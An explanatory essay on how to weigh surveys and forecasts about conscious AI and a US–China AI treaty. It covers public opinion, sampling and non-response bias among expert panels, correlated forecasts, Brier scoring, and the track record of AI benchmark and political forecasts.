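The best reason to treat public support as evidence is that it changes what governments can do. Leaders who already want an agreement take less of a political risk if most voters agree with them, and legislators have less reason to block it. Support that has little effect in an ordinary year could matter a good deal after an accident, when governments want a response the public will accept. Sentience Institute also cites research showing that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy.

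Specialists disagree about how much public pressure would affect AI governance. In Brandt and Segal's survey, 44% thought that large protests against AI would make its governance more coherent, but 35% thought they would have minimal effect. Protests are a much stronger signal than polls, because answering a poll takes almost no effort. Dreksler and colleagues caution that survey answers may not show how much people care about an issue compared with their other concerns, or whether they would act on their views.

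A popular treaty can still fail. In October 1999, polls showed large majorities of Americans in favour of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the US Senate, where it needed two-thirds of the votes, rejected it by 51 to 48. Most voters evidently didn't care enough about the issue to make opposing the treaty politically risky for senators.

An AI treaty that includes both the United States and China also requires more than American support. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the US government seriously seeks a treaty by 2035. If it does, there is a 50% chance that China is willing to negotiate, and if both are willing, a 50% chance that they agree on terms and ratify them. The chance of a treaty is then

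20% × 50% × 50% = 5%

In an invented example where a treaty has a 5% chance, if public pressure doubled the chance that the US government seeks one, the chance of a treaty would also double, but only to 10%. Even a very large effect on one government could therefore leave a treaty unlikely.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same support twice. The AIMS majorities were public well before the Metaculus forecasts of a US–China treaty fell in 2025, so forecasters may already have taken that support into account. A new poll with a similar result would be little reason to raise the forecasts. A large rise in support would be a better reason, if the pollster asked the same question in a similar questionnaire. Candidates starting to win elections on the issue would be a better reason still, because governments would then have a reason to act even if they didn't want a treaty.

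## How much does the answer depend on who is asked?

Forecasts of conscious AI seem to vary more among types of specialist than between AI researchers and the general public. AI researchers and US adults both gave a median date of 2050. But within Caviola and Saad's expert panel, the median probability of a digital mind by 2040 ranged from 15% among professional forecasters to 50.5% among digital minds researchers. Few groups have given dates for conscious AI or a treaty, so most of the evidence on how communities differ comes from questions about human-level AI.

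### How pollsters find respondents

A survey of a profession usually starts with a sampling frame, the list of people the pollster could invite. Dreksler and colleagues randomly selected 10,550 people to invite from a list of researchers who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The emails reached 9,407 people, and 582 answered at least the first question, a response rate of 6.2%.

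The invitation offered the equivalent of $50 and mentioned AI but not consciousness. People who found machine consciousness fascinating or absurd therefore had no special reason to accept or decline. They could still quit when they saw the questions, and 80 of the 582 didn't finish. Some may have run out of time, since the survey took researchers a median of 30 minutes.

For the public sample, Dreksler and colleagues recruited people through the website Prolific and set quotas for sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Quotas make a sample match the population on the chosen traits, but not on others, such as how much people use chatbots. In the AIMS comparison, Prolific users had talked to AI far more often than people in an Ipsos sample.

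Caviola and Saad recruited through research networks and professional contacts, because a random sample of AI authors would have contained hardly anyone who had studied digital minds. This method tends to leave out people who find digital minds far-fetched, since they seldom write about them or join those networks. One participant expected that social scientists in general would be too sceptical about digital minds, but that the less sceptical ones would be more likely to take the survey.

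This route also reached few people who build AI commercially. Only two participants worked in industry, compared with 27 in academia and 22 in other research organisations, even though the panel expected companies to lead the development of digital minds.

For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues listed prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Of the 4,013 people on their full lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was 11% for policy researchers but only 3.5% for industry staff, even though LEAP offers experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The panel of 339 experts also includes people whom other invitees recommended.

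Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 from a company that keeps a list of them, and 60 took part.

### Do the people who decline have different opinions?

A low response rate doesn't necessarily distort a result. For an average, the error caused by non-response is

error = share who didn't respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The AI researchers in the Dreksler survey gave an average probability of 34% for conscious AI by 2034. If the people who didn't respond would have averaged 24%, the survey's average would be about 9.4 points too high, given its response rate of 6.2%. Raising the response rate to 15% would only reduce the error to 8.5 points. If both groups had the same average, the error would be zero at either response rate. Knowing how respondents differ from non-respondents is therefore more useful than knowing the response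 rate alone.

Pollsters don't know what non-respondents think, but they can look for indirect signs. Grace and colleagues did this in several ways for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. They used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

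These differences would distort the forecast only if the underrepresented groups had different expectations. Most of the traits had no statistically significant association with when people expected human-level AI. Education was the exception, as researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

Even that large difference probably had little effect on the overall date. About 39% of the respondents who forecast this milestone and gave their region of study had a first degree from Asia. If people with such degrees responded at 84% of the average rate, they would make up about 46% of the profession. Correcting for that seven-point gap would make the average date less than a year earlier.

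Grace and colleagues also checked whether the survey had mainly attracted people with a strong interest in the subject. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when human-level AI would arrive. Even if this group had given the earliest dates and were removed from the sample, the median would move only from the 50th to about the 54th of every 100 original answers, ranked from earliest to latest.

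None of these checks can detect a difference in opinion between researchers with similar jobs, degrees and citation counts. A researcher who expects rapid progress might be more willing than an otherwise similar colleague to spend 16 minutes answering questions about it. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out roughly what to expect.

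A stronger test would persuade some of the reluctant people to answer. AI Impacts offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another, found that payment raised the response rate substantially, and then offered it to everyone. If a pollster kept two such groups separate and the better-paid group gave later dates, the people who normally decline would probably be more sceptical than those who accept. The test would still miss people who decline however much they are offered.

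Murphy and colleagues measured non-response and also tried to correct for it, by giving overrepresented people less weight and underrepresented people more. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes risks from AI seriously, made up 14% of LEAP's invitees but 28% of its respondents. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. If the weights corrected only for ties to effective altruism, each respondent with those ties would count as half a person and each of the others as about 1.2.

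The weighting made no meaningful difference to LEAP's main results. This suggests that imbalances in the traits it adjusted for didn't distort those results much, but the method assumes that the lab employees who answered are similar to the colleagues who didn't. People working on the most advanced systems may have been too busy to take part, or their employers may have discouraged them. Giving their colleagues extra weight wouldn't make up for their missing knowledge.

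### How much weight can seven forecasters bear?

The median of 15% among Caviola and Saad's professional forecasters is far below those of the three larger groups, which were 50.5% for digital minds researchers, 50% for AI research and policy experts, and 35% for philosophers and other academics. This gap is weak evidence that people with forecasting experience are much more sceptical, because only seven forecasters took part and their median is just the fourth-highest answer. Even if the seven were a random sample of professional forecasters, we would need the whole range from their lowest answer to their highest to be at least 95% confident of including the profession's median. They weren't a random sample, and they came through the same kinds of networks as the other participants.

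The gap between the larger groups is less fragile but still hard to interpret. Studying digital minds may give people good reasons to expect them soon, or people who already expected them soon may have been more likely to choose the subject. Either effect would produce a high median among digital minds researchers.

The mix of groups modestly affects the panel's overall result. Weighting the four medians by group size gives an average of 41%. If the panel had included 18 forecasters instead of seven, and their median had stayed the same, the average would have been 38%. This comparison is rough because an average of group medians isn't the median of the whole panel, but it suggests that the number of forecasters alone didn't determine the result.

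### Human-level AI in different communities

More groups have given dates for human-level AI, but they were rarely answering the same question. The table shows the year by which each group thought the event in its question was 50% likely to have happened.

| Who answered | When | What had to happen | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users | 2023 | AI can do expert humans' intellectual tasks | 2030 |
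| Effective Altruism Forum users | Dec 2025 | AI can do expert humans' intellectual tasks | 2035 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| 1,714 published AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply, assuming science isn't disrupted | 2047 |
| 774 published AI researchers | Oct 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
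| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2047 |

The dates for published researchers come from averaged curves, while the others are medians of individual answers. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

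The two LEAP groups offer the cleanest comparison in the table because they answered the same question at the same time. Their dates in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* are only three years apart. The two groups also largely agreed in LEAP's first surveys in 2025, and computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed little.

The public differed more from the experts in those surveys. For example, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. So the agreement between AI researchers and the public on conscious AI doesn't extend to every question about AI.

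But changing the question can have a much larger effect than changing the group. AI Impacts' dates for tasks and occupations came from the same survey but were 69 years apart. No two groups in the table that answered the same question were nearly that far apart.

The AI safety leaders and the published researchers gave different answers both because they are different groups of people and because they were asked different questions. The leaders' definition of an automatable job was almost the same as AI Impacts', but AI had to automate only 90% of roles. The leaders could therefore ignore the hardest 10%, which may have pushed the researchers' date for automating all occupations into the next century.

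The leaders also answered more than two years after the researchers, when many forecasts had already shifted to earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. If the researchers' date for every task had also moved eight years earlier, it would now be 2039, still six years later than the AI safety leaders' 2033.

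Selection probably explains some of the remaining difference. Someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to spend a career trying to keep it from causing a catastrophe. All 59 leaders gave a year between 2027 and 2045, and the middle half of their answers ran only from 2031 to 2036. That narrow range may reflect agreement among people who know the subject well, but it could also arise if people who expected later dates seldom entered the field or received an invitation.

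A similar problem affects the polls on the two discussion sites. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* suggests that the typical effective altruist would give a later date than the people who voted, and that people working on AI safety would give an earlier one. LessWrong's date is earlier even though its poll is older. If its users have since moved to earlier dates, as Metaculus users did, the real difference between the sites is more than five years.

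LEAP's assumption also makes its dates look earlier than they are. The median expert gave the assumption an 80% chance of coming true, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. Comparing 2050 directly with the AI safety leaders' 2033 therefore understates how much the two groups disagree about timing, although their definitions also differ.

### Who is an expert on conscious AI?

People who build AI know which systems are feasible and what their employers plan to build next. Their knowledge is relevant because the first digital mind may well be a machine learning system. Respondents to the Dreksler survey also valued technical AI researchers' opinions highly.

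But people who can build an AI system don't necessarily know whether it feels anything. Dreksler and colleagues point out that AI researchers may understand mental capacities differently from people who study the mind. People in the AI industry also disagree. Microsoft's head of AI has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has started a research programme on it. Employees may also hesitate to contradict their company's position. Most published AI researchers don't work on the most advanced systems, so Dreksler and colleagues suggest surveying the people who do.

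Consciousness scientists and philosophers of mind are better placed to judge what experience requires. They can tell whether a proposed sign of consciousness is based on a serious theory or merely on how human a chatbot sounds. The main objection to relying on them is that they disagree about those theories, and many have no special knowledge of how AI will develop. A philosopher who is certain that computers can be conscious might have no idea whether companies will build a conscious one by 2035 or 2085.

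A pollster could ask each group about the part it knows. Suppose consciousness scientists think there is a 60% chance that computers can be conscious, and AI developers think that, if so, there is a 70% chance that someone will build a conscious one by 2050. Multiplying these gives a combined forecast of 42%. But developers can't estimate the second number without knowing what consciousness requires, so the pollster would have to describe a theory of consciousness, ask the developers when a system could satisfy it, and ask the scientists how likely the theory is to be true.

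Trained forecasters are used to turning vague beliefs into probabilities and considering how often similar predictions have come true. They may also have less personal or professional stake in whether machines can be conscious. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. However, superforecasters mostly earned the title in geopolitical tournaments, where they could learn from their mistakes once the outcomes were known, and nobody can give them similar feedback on when machines became conscious.

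### Who is an expert on a treaty?

Superforecasters have much more relevant experience with treaty questions than with questions about AI consciousness. Many of the questions on which they built their records also depended on what governments did and had outcomes that anyone could check. Forecasters don't need to settle a philosophical dispute to tell whether two governments have started negotiating.

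Diplomats and treaty lawyers know things that outsiders easily miss, such as which clauses a government will refuse and how long ratification usually takes. Their estimates should be especially useful for distinguishing when a treaty is signed from when it takes effect. But officials involved in talks may feel obliged to sound hopeful, and experience with slow negotiations could lead them to underestimate how quickly governments would act after a serious AI accident. AI developers could help with that part of the forecast, and with whether inspectors could detect a secret training run.

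LEAP has no separate group of diplomats or treaty lawyers. Its policy group comes mainly from think tanks and research institutes such as Brookings and RAND, and about two-thirds of the experts who answered its first round lived in North America. A panel forecasting a treaty between the United States and China would ideally include people who know how decisions are made in Beijing. The existing treaty dates come mostly from a few dozen Metaculus users who chose to answer the question, whatever their background.

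### When forecasters can see each other's answers

Platform users may also influence one another. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual argument for averaging many people's judgements depends on those judgements being independent, so that one person's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. If users adjust their forecasts towards a group forecast shown on the screen, they start to share errors.

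Suppose five people forecast a treaty one after another. The first thinks it has a 40% chance, and the other four think 10%. Everyone after the first sees the current median and enters a number halfway between it and their own view. The five forecasts are then about 40%, 25%, 21%, 18% and 17%. Their median is 21%, although four of the five believe the chance is 10%. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which would lower the result somewhat, but the first person's view would still affect every later forecast.

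Someone who knows little about treaties can reasonably copy the group's median, since this will probably score better than guessing. But a copied forecast adds no information, even though it makes the group look larger.

Statisticians can estimate how much information remains when forecasters make similar errors. If n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of

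n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For the 22 people who forecast whether the United States and China would both be party to an AI treaty, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the effective number to about four. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about two. The actual correlation is unknown, and some of it would exist even if the forecasts were hidden, because users read the same news and may share the same assumptions.

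A platform can reduce copying by hiding the group forecast until a user has entered their own. Ordinary surveys avoid the problem because respondents answer privately, but it can return when a survey is repeated. LEAP's participants can compare their forecasts with the rest of the panel's when the results come out, and Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat questions from the second year. If the experts' dates then move closer together, they may have learned from each other's reasons or simply moved towards the published median. Asking some new experts who haven't seen the earlier results would help show which happened.

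## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests, though their record on other AI milestones is mixed. In politics, skilled forecasters do well on questions that close within about a year, but researchers have checked few forecasts made decades ahead. Forecasters have no track record on conscious AI because nobody can establish which forecasts came true.

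### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- if it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

Analysts average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. According to Levermore (2023), who scored part of AI Impacts' 2016 survey, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, and one who answers with random percentages scores about 0.33.

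Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Forecasters can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

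Both measures need many settled questions. Suppose one forecaster gives conscious AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, another gives it 10%, and everyone can tell that it hasn't arrived by then. The first forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 90%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second, but only by 53% to 47%. The result is even weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100, because people who agree about 2030 can disagree about the rest of the century.

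### Dated milestones

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing simple computer code. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had achieved ten of them. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine by then. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to be achieved 1.5 times sooner (0.29). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked the same survey, also concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

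They were less good at predicting *which* tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Levermore randomly shuffled the researchers' forecasts among the tasks and got a much worse score of 0.31, but he did this only once. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, based on the figures in his table. The researchers therefore had some idea of the order, and probably a slightly better one than their score suggests, because Levermore rounded most forecasts down. AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

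Some individual forecasts were far off in each direction:

| Task | 50% likely by, according to the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | not achieved by February 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay that would get high marks | 2023 | achieved in 2022, or not by February 2023, depending on the judge |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | achieved by February 2023 |
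| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | apparently achieved in 2025 |

The score depends a lot on who judges the milestones. Asterisk counted the essay milestone as a success, while Levermore didn't. According to the forum version of his analysis, Levermore also changed his mind about two other milestones, which moved the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21. They would have scored 0.25 by always answering 50%, so the change moved them a third of the way to that score.

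Later forecasts aren't necessarily better, either. The 2016 researchers gave the essay even odds by 2023, which was close on either judgement. In the mid-2022 survey, months before ChatGPT's release, researchers still thought the essay was years away, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that researchers in the later waves gave later dates for 15 of them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), however, reports that researchers in a 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than in 2016. Part of the shift to later dates may come from the method. AI Impacts kept asking about the old tasks whether or not AI could already do them, and its fitted curves start on the day of the survey, so even a task already achieved gets a date in the future.

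The mathematics forecast now looks the least accurate. In 2016 researchers gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031. In early 2023 that low estimate looked sensible and improved their Brier score. But in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human score was 90. The finding that the 2016 researchers predicted the pace of progress correctly therefore covers only the first six years. A new check would probably find that their mathematics forecast was too slow by decades.

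It is too early to score most of the 2023 survey's forecasts. Researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028. Today's coding agents can arguably do this already, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because about half of the events that well-calibrated forecasters predict should happen before their 50% date.

### Benchmark scores

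AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. Judges have less room to disagree about benchmark results than about the quality of a history essay, and forecasts of these results have usually been too low.

In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They expected 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the forecasts were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts were further off than the forecasters.

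A larger set of results comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across these questions, which included some on climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, and systems scored higher than they had expected on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

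In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, as Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the Institute. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test (convincing a questioner that it is human), answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game. The errors on benchmarks are some reason to prefer the experts' earlier date, but they don't show that 2046 is right, since the experts had underestimated progress too.

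LEAP, the Institute's recurring panel, made the same kind of error in a survey that closed in December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

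That miss is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem adds almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could change the score by as much as it was forecast to rise over several years. The median forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question will resolve at 33% or more whatever later models score. Some panelists may have forecast higher, though, since LEAP's experts can disagree widely. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

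Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checked one-year forecasts from people who mostly expected rapid progress, half of whom thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, and for Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills.

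People who expect human-level AI soon therefore seem to have predicted recent benchmark results more accurately. That makes their dates more credible, but someone who correctly predicts a year of progress on FrontierMath can still misjudge how much progress human-level AI requires. Companies also train their models with well-known benchmarks in mind, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness at other work.

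### Dates that move

Nobody can yet score the headline forecast in the AI Impacts surveys, the date for machines outperforming people at every task. It is possible to see how far the date has moved:

| Fieldwork | 50% likely by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| June–August 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio about the survey AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave, which was Grace's preliminary figure. The date for automating every occupation also moved, from 2116 to 2098, so the gap between the two definitions remains very wide.

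The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in participants probably doesn't explain the shift. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to the others.

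If the newer date is closer to the truth, researchers' forecasts in 2016 and 2022 were much too late. That is far from certain, because researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT, and the only way to be sure is to wait. Someone who expects the next survey to give an earlier date should already have moved their own forecast earlier, but the surveys don't show whether respondents have done so. The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

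Metaculus's closely watched forecast for "weakly general AI", which asks when a single system will pass a specified set of tests, has recently moved later. According to Hadshar, the median was 2028 in October 2022, after moving about six years closer during that year. It stood at April 2027 in August 2025, but by July 2026, after almost four years of rapid progress in AI, it had returned to 2028, with a median of August.

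Some of this slippage is expected because the event hasn't happened yet. In August 2025 the median was 20 months away. If forecasters thought the event had the same chance of happening each month until it happened, the median would stay 20 months away, and in July 2026 it would have been March 2028. The passage of time alone could therefore account for 11 of the 16 months. The other five months suggest that forecasters became slightly more pessimistic about the tests, or about how soon anyone would run them on one system.

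Older predictions also include many that were too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critics of expert surveys often point to this pattern. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, said that such polls "don't have a good track record". The article also mentions a 2012 study in which experts' predictions were no more accurate than other people's.

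That study, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is less damning than the article implies. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, whenever the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like amateurs', and like those of predictions that had already failed. But most of the dates were still in the future, so the study couldn't show whether experts or amateurs were more accurate.

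The latest AI Impacts survey's estimate of 18 years falls within that familiar range, which is a reason for some suspicion. But researchers in 2016 put the event 45 years away, so they weren't simply giving an estimate in that range out of habit.

Some older surveys will take even longer to check. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, some participants chose "more than 50 years", an answer that could be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed before 2056. Others chose "never", which can't be confirmed at any date. Many of the participants were probably students, as AI Impacts notes, so the poll wouldn't tell us much about experts anyway.

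### Political forecasts

Forecasts about governments are a closer comparison for treaties than forecasts about AI benchmarks. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. He later wrote that their accuracy had declined towards chance for events about five years away.

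Later tournaments gave more encouraging results. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a competition in which research teams tested ways of improving forecasts of world events. One of the most useful was to combine many people's forecasts. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), the combined forecasts of superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters. (These scores aren't comparable with the 0.21 for AI researchers, because the questions were different and some tournaments use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large.)

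The tournaments show that some people are consistently better than others at forecasting politics. However, the typical question covered about a year and had a precise outcome, such as whether a president would win re-election. A question about a US–China treaty by 2040 has an equally clear outcome, but forecasters may have to wait many years to learn it.

The best evidence on longer forecasts comes from a 2023 study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders, even at short range. Accuracy also declined faster at longer ranges for borders than for nuclear weapons.

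This gives some reason to trust long-range forecasts of arms control, since decisions about nuclear weapons also depend on slow political and technical processes. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects on which change is slow and rare. Forecasts about AI governance may be less accurate, because an accident or a new model could change governments' positions within months.

There are few other studies to go by. For *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser searched for old long-range forecasts and found that most were too vague to score or came without probabilities. Hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasting properly, so the lack of a clear answer isn't evidence that people are bad at it.

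It is also unclear how much political forecasts could improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that AI forecasting systems are close to the accuracy of the best humans and improving quickly. If they stop improving at about that level, the best humans may already be near the limit of how predictable world events are. In that case, better forecasters still couldn't give a precise date for a treaty in the 2030s.

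### What carries over to conscious AI and treaties?

According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, superforecasters' skill doesn't necessarily transfer between domains, and subject experts often forecast poorly even in their own field.

The benchmark record bears on only part of a forecast about conscious AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that a computer could be conscious and a 50% chance that, if so, someone will build a conscious one by 2050. The overall chance is 35%. If past benchmark results persuade the researcher that AI will advance faster, the second estimate might rise to 70% and the overall chance to 49%. But no benchmark result can show whether the first estimate was right. Raising the second is also debatable, because AI systems might keep getting better at mathematics and programming without coming any closer to having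 experiences.

Forecasts of when conscious AI companions will arrive can't be checked later unless scientists find a test for consciousness. The only resolved question about consciousness that drew a sizeable group of forecasters was about how philosophers would answer the PhilPapers survey, not when AI would become conscious.

Treaty forecasts can be checked against outcomes, but an unbroken run of correct forecasts can be misleading. Suppose two countries sign a treaty in the twentieth year after someone proposes it. Every year, a sceptic gives a 0% chance of signing that year, while a second forecaster gives 5%. On the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), the sceptic scores 0 for 19 years and 1 in the last, for an average of 0.05. The second forecaster's average is almost the same, at 0.0475, even though the sceptic treated the treaty as impossible and the second forecaster's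 5% matched how often it happened.

Before the twentieth year, the sceptic even looks more accurate. The Metaculus users who gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance for 2025 likewise favoured the correct outcome, but so did everyone who thought such a treaty could never happen. A logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses would penalise the sceptic far more heavily, but only once the countries had signed.

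Paying people for accuracy has the same limitation. The 2022 tournament offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for some questions it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). It couldn't offer a useful prize for being right about 2100.

The usual reply is that a record on related questions is better than no record. Someone who dismisses every forecast of conscious AI or a treaty still has to decide how urgently to prepare, and will rely on an untested guess of their own. It makes sense to prefer a treaty forecast from someone whose 20% forecasts about summits and ratification votes have come true about 20% of the time over one from someone with no such record.

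The reply is right, but it supports only modest trust. Levermore thought the 2016 researchers' results should move a sceptic "slightly" towards their timelines, and he had found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. A good record on diplomatic questions deserves considerable weight for a treaty by 2030, because the deadline is close and the events are similar. It deserves less weight for a treaty by 2040. A forecaster's record gives almost no reason to prefer their answer on whether a computer can be conscious at all, and the arguments for that answer matter more.
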